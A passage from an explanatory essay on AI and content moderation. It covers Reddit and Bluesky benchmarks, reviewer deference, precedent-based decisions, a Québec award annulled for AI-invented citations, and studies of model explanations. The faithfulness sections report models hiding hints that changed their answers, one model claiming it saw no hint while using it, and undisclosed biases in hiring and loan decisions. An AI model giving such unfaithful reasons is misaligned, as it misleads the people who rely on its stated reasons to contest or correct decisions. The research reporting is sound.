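Nothing in that sentence suggests a violation. The moderators may have been reacting to the thread or the user's history, which were not part of RoBERTa's input. A low score shows only that RoBERTa could not predict the outcome from the comment alone, and someone with the whole record might not find the case hard. Undisputed bot actions also scored low, perhaps because the bots acted on something outside the text, such as the age of an account, or because they were often wrong and nobody noticed.

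### Newer models and more context

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong et al., 2026) tested a newer model and gave it more of what moderators see. The researchers collected 13,371 comments to which a Reddit moderator had replied citing a rule, and paired each with a comment from the same discussion that had drawn no action. Models had to name the broken rule or answer that none was broken. Always answering "none" is right half the time.

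GPT-5.2 scored 55.0 percent when it saw only the comment and the community's description and rules, and 57.7 percent when it also saw the thread, the original post and labels for who was speaking. The lack of that added context therefore explains only a little of the difficulty, at least for this model. User histories and a community's unwritten habits could still matter. GPT-5.2 did worst on rules that depend on such habits, scoring 43 percent on bans on low-effort comments compared with 69 percent on civility rules.

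The task is stricter than deciding whether to remove a comment, because the model must choose the same rule the moderator cited. In a discussion of a hotel in Santa Monica, one user told another that they must work for the investor Dell, and then insulted Dell. GPT-5.2 chose the rule on respecting others, but the moderator had cited a rule against calling people paid shills. The answer counted as wrong, even though either rule would justify removal.

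*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, October 2026) reports almost the same test on Jev, a model that selects from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Given similar past rulings from the same community, Jev scored 58.3 percent, mostly by clearing comments. It recognized 90 percent of the compliant comments but named the right rule for only 26.5 percent of the violations. In six large communities with many past rulings, its score rose to 72.5 percent. Neither study separates out the comments on which moderators disagreed, so the finding that models do little better than chance on those comments still comes only from the six models above, none of which is a leading model today.

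Reddit has begun to replace word filters with language models. Android Authority reported in August 2026 that the company had tested a tool called Rules Hub in over 700 communities. The tool uses models to judge whether a post violates a rule's intent, which should at least prevent removals triggered by letters within a word such as "entrenched". Moderators can set it to remove suspected violations automatically or flag them for human review.

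### The last action as the correct answer

*The Gray Area* treats the last action in the log as correct because that action determined what users saw. For the comment that moderators removed, restored and removed again, a model that answers "approve" agrees with one moderator but is marked wrong because the other acted later. If a third moderator had reviewed the comment the next day, the answer counted as correct might have changed.

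The logs also don't show whether moderators agreed with a removal or missed it, because a moderator who reads a removed comment and leaves it removed creates no entry, and neither does one who never sees it. Kachwala and colleagues face a similar problem, since the comments they treat as compliant are ones that no moderator had replied to. Some opposite actions in the logs involve no disagreement, as when moderators take down a heated thread and later reinstate it.

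Another danger is grading people against the final outcome. X's Community Notes, where users rate proposed corrections to posts, scores contributors partly by whether they agreed with the eventual consensus. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) found that contributors with minority views then conformed strategically and that engagement with controversial posts fell. A moderation team that scored its members, or trained its model, by the last action could similarly eliminate disagreement without improving any decision.

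The 24 communities may not resemble the rest of Reddit either. All of them chose to publish their logs, and most discuss politics or other controversial subjects.

A moderator who overrules a colleague often knows what the colleague decided, so the share of disputed comments does not measure inter-rater reliability. Measuring that requires an experiment in which people judge the same comments separately.

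### Police experts with and without the earlier votes

*Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026) reports a study with the Dutch National Police, whose specialists classify suspected child sexual abuse material every day. Confirmed files go into databases that platforms use to find and remove copies automatically, so one mistake can spread widely. The police therefore enter a file only after three matching votes.

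One specialist sorted 2,031 images and videos into abuse material, animal pornography or other, and two colleagues then classified them again. The colleagues could not see anyone else's vote on 1,000 of the items, but for the other 1,031 they could open a tab that showed the earlier votes.

| | Blind | Earlier votes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 89.4% | 97.1% |
| Cohen's kappa, all files | 0.670 | 0.893 |
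| Cohen's kappa, images | 0.601 | 0.893 |
| Cohen's kappa, videos | 0.812 | 0.829 |

Comparing kappas from different samples can mislead, but the overall comparison is reasonable here because the published figures imply similar levels of chance agreement, about 68 and 73 percent. Two trained professionals, working independently with a legal definition and only three categories, disagreed on about one file in ten. A police specialist had picked the files for variety, so this rate does not describe their ordinary caseload.

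Agreement is lower among less specialized reviewers. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arabic-speaking annotators judged Facebook posts about the Palestine-Israel conflict. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.522 when they applied Facebook's written standards and 0.366 when they gave their own opinion.

The police experts' agreement may have risen because they followed the earlier vote, which Rottier and colleagues call a "follow the leader" effect. In a discussion afterward, one said they had looked at the others' answers in some doubtful cases, and one was more likely to align with a colleague they knew and trusted. The experts may also have improved with practice, since the blind phase came first, or the difference may reflect the different files used in the two phases. The experiment had only two reviewers, so one person's habits could affect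 the result considerably. When reviewer A voted third instead of second, agreement rose from 96.2 to 98.0 percent, which suggests that A was slightly more open to influence than B.

The reviewers could see the earlier votes but did not always follow them. The three votes were not unanimous in 8.4 percent of the files. The two reviewers disagreed with each other in only 2.9 percent, so in about 5.5 percent they must have agreed with each other and rejected the first vote. One reviewer said they would not follow a vote they could not defend in court.

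A reviewer is sometimes right to follow a colleague's vote. Reviewers disagreed most often because one recognized an apparently neutral image as part of a known illegal series and the other did not. The vote of the one who recognized the series is useful evidence, but the other reviewer can't tell from the vote alone whether it was based on knowledge or a guess. A note naming the series would make that clear.

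### What a reviewer should see first

Agreement is weaker evidence when a reviewer has already seen the first verdict than when people decide separately. If a platform reports that its human reviewers uphold 97 percent of a model's removals, the model may be accurate, the reviewers may be deferring to it, or both.

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) suggests how large the effect could be when a machine goes first. Five reviewers checked AI-generated video advertisements with an AI judge's list of suspected faults in front of them. They accepted 75 percent of its findings about how the product looked, but only 46 percent of those findings were correct when measured against labels from people who could not see the list. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since a list can point out real faults that an unaided viewer misses. Still, a person who reviews a model's removal is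 in much the same position, and often has less time.

Rottier and colleagues advise against making non-blind review the default. They recommend blind review by three experts for files that may serve in criminal investigations, and two reviewers for most other purposes, with a third when someone flags an item as uncertain. Alipour and colleagues suggest sending ambiguous comments to several moderators. *Venire* (2024) describes a system that uses machine learning to help moderators choose cases for a panel. Its developers tested it with people playing the role of new moderators of the subreddit r/ChangeMyView, so the test doesn't establish that panels produce better decisions in a working community. A panel would lose much of its value if its members saw one another's votes.

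A reviewer hearing an appeal can read the comment, the thread, the rule and the user's objection, and record a provisional verdict before seeing the first verdict and its reasons. The review can't be entirely blind, because the reviewer has to know what the user is contesting. Reviewers who change their minds after reading the first verdict can write down why. This takes longer than simply upholding the first verdict, but it would suit both a subreddit's own moderators and the outside bodies that hear users' appeals in the European Union. It would also give the platform two independent verdicts on every appealed comment, which it could use to calculate how often its decision-makers agree.

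## Bluesky: deciding from written rules or from past rulings

Alipour and colleagues scored models against the last Reddit moderator's action. A benchmark built from Bluesky posts instead uses the verdicts of two people who judged every post separately, looking only at the post itself. It also compares how well models apply a platform's standards when given the written policy and when shown posts the platform has already ruled on.

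Bluesky is a social network with about 40 million users that publishes the labels its moderation service applies. Depending on the label and the user's settings, the app hides the post, covers it with a warning or only displays the label. Software applies the labels for sexual content, gore and self-harm, while human moderators apply "rude", "intolerant" and "threat". *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) found that the median delay before a label appeared in 2025 was 7.1 seconds for "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude".

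### Four sets of a thousand posts

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModerationBench, a benchmark of 4,000 posts in four equal sets.

| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Unsafe, by human verdict | Posts on which the two labelers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Drawn evenly from all posts | 2.7% | 31 |
| Moderated | Labeled by Bluesky, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% | 163 |
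| Near-moderated | Unlabeled, but most similar to the moderated posts | 34.6% | 120 |
| Safe | Published by verified organizations | 0% | 0 |

Two of the researchers each labeled every post, after a pilot of 100 posts in which they agreed on how to treat hard cases. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.813. They disagreed mostly about rudeness, intolerance and threats, which are also the labels Bluesky leaves to people. A third researcher settled most of the disagreements. None of the three was a professional moderator.

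### Rules in increasing detail

The policy given to the models is about 3,000 words long. One part defines the labels, another gives Bluesky's community guidelines, and a third lists what each label covers and exempts. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers reconstructed the third part. They had a model rewrite the documentation of Hive, the image classifier Bluesky uses, and added notes on the three human labels from Bluesky's transparency report.

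When the models had only the definitions, they flagged far more random posts than the human labelers did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25 percent. The community guidelines alone helped less. For example, the definition of "rude" mentions crude language, but only the detailed rules exempt swearing at a situation rather than a person.

The table gives F1 for finding unsafe posts, first with the full written policy and then with past rulings as examples.

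| System | Random, policy | Random, examples | Near-moderated, policy | Near-moderated, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 4 (downloadable) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Bluesky's own service | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Bluesky's zeros result from the study's design, because the near-moderated set contains only posts that its service had not labeled. The comparison on random posts is fairer but rests on few posts. The published rates fit a set with 24 unsafe posts, of which Bluesky's service found 3 and Gemini found 16. Bluesky flagged no safe posts, and Gemini flagged 13. Finding more unsafe posts may seem worth 13 wrong flags in a sample of 1,000, but the same error rate would have produced about 15 million wrong flags across the 1.14 billion posts the researchers collected over ten months.

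The scores also measure agreement with the researchers' reading of the policy, which Bluesky's moderators may not share. On the moderated posts, every model in the table scored 0.92 with the written policy. Bluesky's service scored 0.91 on these posts simply because it had flagged them all.

### Past rulings as examples

For the second approach, Majumdar and colleagues replaced the guidelines and detailed rules with past posts. The models still received the label definitions, along with ten posts that Bluesky had given each label and ten safe posts. Typical examples, those closest to the average for their label, worked best.

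Gemini did almost equally well with the policy and with the examples. Its scores of 0.60 and 0.59 are consistent with the same number of correct flags and a difference of one false flag, 13 under the policy and 14 under the examples. Gemma 4's two scores were also similar, but its results changed more. With examples it found 92 percent of the unsafe random posts, up from 67 percent with the policy, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 42 to 31 percent. A platform that sends every flag to a human reviewer might accept more false flags in order to catch more unsafe posts, but one that hides posts automatically probably should not.

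Using examples was much slower and more expensive, partly because many contain images. Examples slowed Gemma 4 by a factor of about 6.5, to around ten posts a minute. Labeling the whole benchmark with Gemini cost $41 using the written policy and $113 using examples. With GPT-5.6, it cost $63 using the policy and $2,001 using examples. Gemini's provider also blocked more requests when the prompt included examples, up to 11.4 percent on the moderated posts, apparently because some examples were explicit.

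### Stable verdicts and conflicting rules

Verdicts on random posts changed little as the written instructions became more detailed. Gemma 4 made the same flagging decision at every level of detail on 95 percent of the posts, and Qwen 3.5, another downloadable model, did so on 96 percent. But stable verdicts are easy to achieve when nearly all the posts are safe, and each model still changed its verdict on 40 or 50 posts, more than the number of unsafe posts in the set. The test also does not measure whether a model gives the same verdict when the same prompt is repeated, since the prompt differed each time.

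On the moderated posts, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 chose among 11 labels, including "no moderation", and their agreement by Gwet's AC1 was 0.78. This isn't comparable with the human labelers' kappa of 0.813. The two coefficients are calculated differently, and the kappa covers all 4,000 posts rather than just the moderated ones. Judging by the published counts of disagreements, the kappa also covers only the choice between safe and unsafe.

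If each labeler judged about as many posts unsafe as were unsafe in the final verdicts, the same counts suggest that the two people's agreement on the moderated posts alone would be roughly 0.40 by kappa and 0.78 by AC1. The AC1 matches the models' score only by coincidence, because two people choosing between two verdicts have fewer ways to disagree than two models choosing among 11 labels.

The researchers then asked the models to explain their verdicts on the moderated posts and quote the policy passages that supported them. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 chose the same label, they also tended to cite the same rules. The rank correlation between how often each model cited each rule was 0.82, but it fell to 0.58 when they chose different labels. The models picked these passages after deciding, so the cited rules may not be what produced the verdicts.

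Many of the disagreements were between "rude" and "safe". One post uses a mocking nickname for a politician, insults him with a string of obscenities and twice calls him useless. Gemma 4 labeled it rude, citing the definition, which covers crude and disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose". Qwen 3.5 labeled it safe, citing the exception for harsh content that includes substantive criticism. The post seems to have little substance, but a politician's record is a normal subject of debate, and the policy does not specify how much argument an insult needs to qualify for the exception.

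Two of the researchers separately reviewed such disagreements and chose which model had decided better, with "both" and "neither" as options. On the rude-or-safe posts, they made the same choice only 40 percent of the time. Adding text to the rules may not help, because the exception, like the definition, is a standard that takes judgment to apply. A flat rule that insults to politicians are never rude would settle whether this post is rude, but it would also protect a user who sends a local councilor the same obscenity every morning.

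### How precedent should produce consistency

A platform can also settle such a question once and follow that ruling afterward. Suppose James Snell's insurer had previously paid a claim for a sunken hot tub, treating the work as landscaping. A claims handler who receives the trampoline claim would look for the most similar past case and find the hot tub. If the hot tub counted as landscaping because of the digging and building, which the trampoline also involved, the handler should follow that decision and pay. If the handler thinks play equipment is different, they can give that difference as the reason for not following the hot tub decision, and Snell can then argue that it should not matter.

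This gives two handlers with the same records a common starting point, so they should reach the same verdict more often. Someone still has to judge which similarities count.

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes a procedure for deciding from past rulings. Software retrieves the 15 most similar past decisions, a person or a model marks the ones that apply, and the software derives the verdict from those. Chen and Zhang compared this with deciding from written guidelines in three Reddit communities and two groups of people who rated how toxic posts were. Verdicts based on past decisions were significantly more accurate in four of the five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for models.

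The human participants also gave their own verdicts after reading the same past cases. In those four groups, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts from the guidelines, so people seem to have benefited from being bound by the cases they had marked as similar, not just from reading them. The fifth group, the subreddit r/AmItheAsshole, showed the opposite pattern.

Chen and Zhang counted a verdict as accurate if it matched what the community or group had decided. Past decisions have an advantage on that measure because they reflect habits that the guidelines leave out. The human verdicts in ModerationBench came from written definitions, which may be one reason examples did no better than rules there.

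ModerationBench also tested using the most similar past posts as examples, and this worked worst. For each new post, it retrieved the ten nearest posts under each label. Across ten models, the rate of false flags on random posts was 28.7 percent with these examples, compared with 17.2 percent with randomly chosen examples and 13.6 percent with typical ones. Posts wrongly labeled "rude" accounted for much of the increase.

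The choice of examples probably explains part of this. Every label had ten examples, but there were only ten safe ones in total, all from verified organizations such as universities and news outlets. A model judging a post by someone who swears about a train delay would therefore be given ten similar posts that Bluesky had labeled rude, and probably none with swearing that Bluesky had left alone. Without such posts, it is hard to learn where the label stops applying.

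Mazzoni and Failla avoided this problem when they adapted ModerationBench for Jev, the model that selects from fixed answers. They retrieved the five most similar posts regardless of verdict, and used human verdicts instead of Bluesky's. Jev's accuracy rose from 84.0 to 86.7 percent and its F1 from 0.73 to 0.79. On Facebook's hate speech policy, past cases raised its share of exactly correct answers from 29.4 to 51.6 percent. Their other model, Laya, benefited much less consistently, so better examples are not enough for every system.

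### When a recorded outcome is wrong

A past case consists of its facts and the outcome someone recorded for it. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied these separately. They wrote 65 refund, warranty and similar requests under nine public policies. All 65 were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which approved each in 25 to 75 percent of trial runs. The model then decided each request with three past cases shown alongside it that differed from the request in only a few details.

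In one request, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes of showering. The policy covers an advertised amenity that does not function, but not a minor inconvenience. Without past cases to consult, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six runs. The researchers then added three weaker claims as past cases, such as one from a guest whose shower head sprayed slightly to one side. DeepSeek approved the refund every time when those claims were recorded as successful, and never when they were recorded as failed.

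The table gives DeepSeek's approval rate over all 65 requests. Without past cases it was 51.5 percent.

| Recorded outcome of the past cases | Past facts that called for approval | Past facts that called for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the recorded outcome of past claims from denied to approved raised approval of the new claim by an average of 39.1 points. But strong past claims made the new one less likely to succeed, because having only ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience compared with having none for an entire winter stay.

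The two effects largely cancel when the records are right, giving approval rates of 40.0 and 32.1 percent. When the records are wrong, the rates are 76.7 and 6.4 percent. This makes some sense, because if the company really did pay for a crooked shower head, a guest who lost hot water has a stronger claim and should win too. A mistaken approval of a hopeless request is therefore a stronger precedent than a correct approval of a good one. But the researchers had told the model to apply the written criteria, which should have limited how much a past mistake could count.

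Warning DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect of the recorded outcomes from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Telling it not to rely on them at all reduced the effect only to 29.1 points. In another test, software retrieved the three most relevant cases from a store of 780. Reversing every outcome in the store moved DeepSeek's decisions 24.9 points toward the reversed outcomes, or 15.6 points when the store held no near-copies of the request.

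Among six newer Claude and GPT models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna followed the recorded outcomes, though less than DeepSeek did. The researchers detected no such tendency in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. That protects these three from bad records, but a company also could not make them consistent by showing them its past decisions. The facts of the past cases still affected all six models, whose approval fell by 13 to 41 points when those cases contained strong claims instead of weak ones.

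Three annotators had agreed on an answer for 39 of the requests, and Sol matched it 94.9 percent of the time without past cases. When the search supplied past cases, agreement with the annotators fell by 15.4 percentage points for Sol and 19.7 for Opus, even though those cases had correct outcomes.

These effect sizes probably do not carry over to an ordinary refund desk. The researchers wrote the cases with an AI assistant, and real files seldom contain three near-copies of a new request. When DeepSeek saw cases written for a different request under the same policy, the recorded outcomes had no clearly detectable effect. Reversing every recorded outcome is also a harsher test than introducing a few scattered errors.

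Errors can still accumulate if a system stores its own verdicts and consults them later, because one mistaken removal then supports the next. Human labelers judged about 16 percent of the moderated Bluesky posts safe, so the risk is real. If a user wins an appeal, the platform should therefore correct the stored case as well as restore the post. Otherwise the system can keep using the overruled decision to remove other people's posts.

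### Similar words that need different verdicts

Software usually finds the nearest past case by comparing texts, which fails when similar words can mean opposite things. Some Black, gay and female speakers use slurs once aimed at them to express pride or affection, which linguists call reclamation. The same sentence from a hostile stranger may be abuse. Treating the two posts alike for their shared wording would look consistent but would be a mistake.

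Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested this on eight older systems: four general models, including GPT-4o, and four built for moderation. They used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement between the systems and the majority of annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance. Nearly all the values for the slur against Black people were negative. WildGuard, one of the moderation models, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

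The researchers then added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This improved F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two of the moderation systems but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. The models' explanations changed more uniformly, repeating phrases from the definitions whichever verdict the model gave and losing details particular to each slur. ShieldGemma, which gives a score instead of an explanation, improved from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly because it became more lenient toward both kinds of use.

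The first prompt put the models at a disadvantage because it didn't tell them to assume, as the annotators had, that the author belonged to the community. The prompt with definitions did, so some of the improvement may come from that instruction rather than from the definitions.

The human benchmark is also weak because the annotators often disagreed. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), who collected the annotations for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, report a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of only 0.06 to 0.21 for the three slurs. In interviews, annotators attributed some of their disagreements to personal history. A model that contradicts the majority on one of these posts may still agree with several members of the community, but this does not excuse a system that flags every reclaimed use.

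Chance and Chang recommend sending such posts to human reviewers. A reviewer who sees only the text will lack the same facts the model lacked, such as who wrote the post and for whom. The author can supply some of them on appeal, for example by pointing to a thread in which two friends are joking. If the platform restores the post, it needs to store that context with the ruling. Otherwise, the next search will match the slur without returning the reason the post was allowed.

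## A Québec award annulled, and whether a model's reasons can be trusted

Someone contesting a verdict usually starts with the reasons for it. This is harder when a model wrote them, because a model can produce reasons for either verdict. Chance and Chang found explanations that repeated the policy's phrases whichever way the model had decided. In April 2026, a Québec court dealt with a cruder failure, an arbitrator's decision that cited nonexistent law.

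### The dispute and the award

The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026) concerns Osman, a company that runs a care residence for adults. Osman signed contracts with a Montreal health authority in August 2019, but its first resident did not arrive until July 2022. Osman claimed about 1,225,000 Canadian dollars for the beds it had kept available in the meantime. The health authority gave its final refusal on November 3, 2021.

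The contracts gave Osman 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ, the association that represents such residences, sent the notice on August 1, 2024, almost three years later. The dispute went to Michel Jeanniot, an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the parties choose in place of a court. After a half-day hearing, Jeanniot dismissed the claim as too late, without considering whether the authority owed the money.

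Osman and ARIHQ had argued that the 90-day limit was void because Québec law gives people three years to sue over a contract and forbids them to agree on a different period. Jeanniot answered that the limit was a forfeiture clause, under which a party loses a right by not acting in time, and that courts accept such clauses when the parties have negotiated them. He cited a law professor's article, three court judgments and an arbitral award.

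None of the five exists. The reference numbers of the three judgments belong to unrelated cases. The closest match for the arbitral award was a real decision by a labor tribunal, but its 30-day limit came from a statute, whereas Jeanniot had cited it as an example of a limit in a contract.

### Why the court annulled the award

An appeal court asks whether a decision was right, at least on the law, as the Eleventh Circuit did when it took a fresh look at James Snell's insurance policy. A Québec court asked to annul an arbitral award may not review the decision in this way. It can annul the award only on grounds listed in the province's Code of Civil Procedure, such as an invalid agreement to arbitrate, a party who had no chance to present its case, a departure from the agreed procedure, or a result contrary to public policy. A mistake about the law is not on the list, so even a surprising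 or legally weak award stands. Parties who choose arbitration accept this risk in return for a final decision by someone they picked.

Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the award violated public policy because it enforced an illegal time limit. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. He reasoned that even if Jeanniot had misread the law and that law protected public policy, a court could annul the award only if the result itself conflicted with fundamental principles. He saw no such conflict, because Québec's Court of Appeal had already enforced a clause that gave a building contractor 120 days to notify a client of a claim.

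The judgment also mentions another arbitrator who reached a different result on the same question, but that did not help Osman either. Two residences can therefore get different answers about the same kind of clause, and the loser cannot ask a court to choose between them.

Their other argument succeeded. The parties had agreed that Jeanniot would decide, and Sheehan held that deciding included writing the reasons. He cited a remark by the Court of Appeal that people often discover a first impression is wrong when they try to justify it in writing. Because the five fictitious sources were the only authorities Jeanniot relied on in his own analysis, Sheehan inferred that he had delegated his authority to an AI tool and failed to review the result. Sheehan did not require expert evidence, because a civil court needs only to find a fact more likely than not.

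The health authority cited immigration cases in which courts had upheld decisions made with the help of a program called Chinook. Sheehan replied that Chinook only displays an applicant's file, and that the evidence in those cases showed an officer had made the decision.

Sheehan ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, but he did not award Osman its money. The new arbitrator could dismiss the claim again and cite the real case about the 120-day clause. Sheehan also noted that the award might have survived an appeal, where a court can uphold a legally sound result despite a flawed procedure.

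Sheehan's conclusion that the breach probably affected the outcome is the most debatable step, because real authority supported a similar clause. But Jeanniot had called the clause a forfeiture clause, and Sheehan found that in Québec only legislation can create a forfeiture. Anyone who had looked up the law would at least have had to rewrite the reasoning. An English court might have required more. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, a challenger in England must show that the arbitrator might well have decided differently, so a challenge could fail if the invented citations made no difference.

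### What lawyers think Jeanniot did wrong

Commentators describe the fault differently, which matters to anyone who uses a model more carefully than Jeanniot did. The law firm Mayer Brown objects to the delegation, saying that AI may assist a decision but must not drive it. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* emphasizes the parties' agreement. They chose Jeanniot, so Jeanniot had to decide. If they had chosen a model, the loser would have had few grounds for annulment.

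Gowling WLG, another law firm, traces the ruling to the right to be heard. Sheehan refers to the principle that whoever decides a case must have heard it, but Osman and ARIHQ had withdrawn their separate complaint about not being heard. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* stresses the link between the unverified authorities and the outcome. On that reading, using AI to draft the award would not have been enough to annul it if Jeanniot had checked the citations.

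Sheehan accepted that using AI is not in itself a ground for annulment, and added that an award might survive if the use was minimal or concerned a less important issue. The judgment therefore does not go as far as the broadest reading, given by Blake (2026) in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, that the award was annulled because AI helped write the reasons. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) extends the guidance to judges, a natural step because Sheehan relied partly on a Canadian Judicial Council guideline that forbids judges to delegate decisions to a computer program.

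The readings give different results for two imaginary arbitrators. Anna lets a model decide the case and draft the award, then checks that every citation is real. Ben decides the case alone, asks a model to add citations and checks none of them. Only Anna is at fault if the problem is delegation, and only Ben is if the problem is relying on unverified authorities.

According to Mayer Brown, Jeanniot told Global Arbitration Review that he drafted the award from his own assessment and then asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities, which he did not validate. If so, he did what Ben did, and the citations would have been misleading even if they had been real, because they played no part in his decision. The court inferred what had happened from the invented sources. A better tool would have found the 120-day case, and nobody would have noticed the problem.

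### Testing whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

A faithful explanation names the considerations that produced the verdict. Researchers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, so they run experiments. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with an added cue that should make no difference. If the verdict changes to match the cue, they check whether the explanation mentions the cue.

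*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives an example based on Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers took posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and asked Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, for its verdict. They then asked again, adding a sentence that said an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong. If the model now clears the poster and writes only about the poster's good intentions, its explanation omits the sentence that changed its verdict.

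The usual score is the share of changed verdicts whose explanations mention the cue. If 200 verdicts change after a cue is added, and 50 of those 200 explanations mention it, the score is 25 percent. But models also change their verdicts when the same question is simply repeated. If 40 of the 200 verdicts would have changed anyway, the cue caused only 160 changes, and the score should be about 31 percent (50 / 160). In the Qwen experiment, the researchers sampled each version of a question once, at a setting that allows random variation, so a single changed verdict does not prove that the expert's opinion caused the change.

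Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "A". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose "A" for the new question and gave other reasons for the choice. Across 13 reasoning tasks, cues that pointed to wrong answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percent.

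Anthropic repeated the exercise in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both models are now well out of date. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model wrote that it saw no hint in the question while using the hint to answer.

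Other results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although it covered only one kind of hint. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model predicted another's behavior better when it could read the other model's explanation. This is useful to a losing party, who wants to know what the system will do if the facts change. Giving the models more time to reason made Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations slightly more informative and had no clear effect on GPT-5.2's.

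An explanation can improve predictions or pass a cue test and still omit something important. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that cue tests plant one known cue and look for one behavior chosen in advance, so they can miss other omissions. A tenant who loses a dispute does not know which cue to test for.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) therefore searches for the cues. Its method varies a characteristic across many applications and checks whether the changed decisions favor one side more often than chance would explain. If they do, and the model's stated reasons don't openly discuss the characteristic, it counts as an unmentioned bias. The researchers found such biases in hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. An omitted factor isn't necessarily unfair, but applicants can't contest it if nobody has disclosed it.

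### Swapping the law

Planted hints are somewhat artificial, since courts do not usually receive notes about what an expert thinks. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tests something closer to Jeanniot's account of his award. The researchers kept the facts of a case fixed and replaced the statute or precedent with an unrelated one. They then read the developing verdict from the internal states of seven downloadable models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

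When the models had to identify the governing authority, they were right 66.7 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. But changing the authority changed the verdict much less reliably. On CaseHOLD, a set of questions about American precedents, the verdict changed in 0 to 21.7 percent of cases. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, it changed in 30.0 to 76.7 percent, and on questions about contract terms in 43.3 to 50.0 percent. Neither the larger models nor one built for legal reasoning did better.

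An unchanged verdict can be reasonable. A good lawyer given the wrong statute may notice, remember the right one and reach the same conclusion. The model may also have recognized the case. Either way, citing a statute is weak evidence that the verdict depended on it. The study does not cover the leading commercial models, which could do better or worse.

A model's reasoning can also stay much the same when its verdict changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) asked models the same questions under different conditions, and they sometimes reversed their answers. The paper compared their reasoning after removing statements about which source the model had relied on. Explanations for opposite answers were 96 percent as similar to each other as explanations for matching answers. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed along with its answers. But a similarity score can miss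 a decisive "not", and two opinions on one case will always share most of their facts. Some models also changed their answers too rarely to support any conclusion.

Asking for better reasons does not seem to fix this. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step of its reasoning was necessary. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the score for how far the model's answers depended on individual steps rose only from 14.1 to 15.4 percent. The test used only 100 short texts, which the model had to classify as positive or negative. A capable model can do this at a glance, and it might rely more on its steps when answering a hard legal question. Still, the Court of Appeal's remark about first impressions assumes that writing reasons can change the writer's mind, which seldom happened in this test.

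### Finding the rule that decides the case

A model also needs to recognize which rules apply before it can give good reasons. The models that disagreed about Bluesky posts could each quote a rule in support, but quoting a rule is easier than working out how several rules fit together. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability using published policies from platforms such as Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok.

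They broke the policies into 93 small rules and recorded 92 relations between them. For example, a rule allowing images of sexual violence when they are shared to condemn it may override a rule banning such images. They then assembled 2,166 posts, each with an image and text. More than half could not be judged from the post alone, because the verdict depended on who would see the post or why someone had shared it.

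The table gives the best score among ten models on each task, along with the average of two human experts on a smaller sample. All but the last row are macro-F1 scores, multiplied by 100.

| Task | Best model | Score | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the rules a post triggers | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how the rules affect one another | Gemini 3.1 | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Tell whether there is enough information to decide | Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.5 | 88.9 |
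| Decide once the missing context is supplied | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1 | 91.5 |
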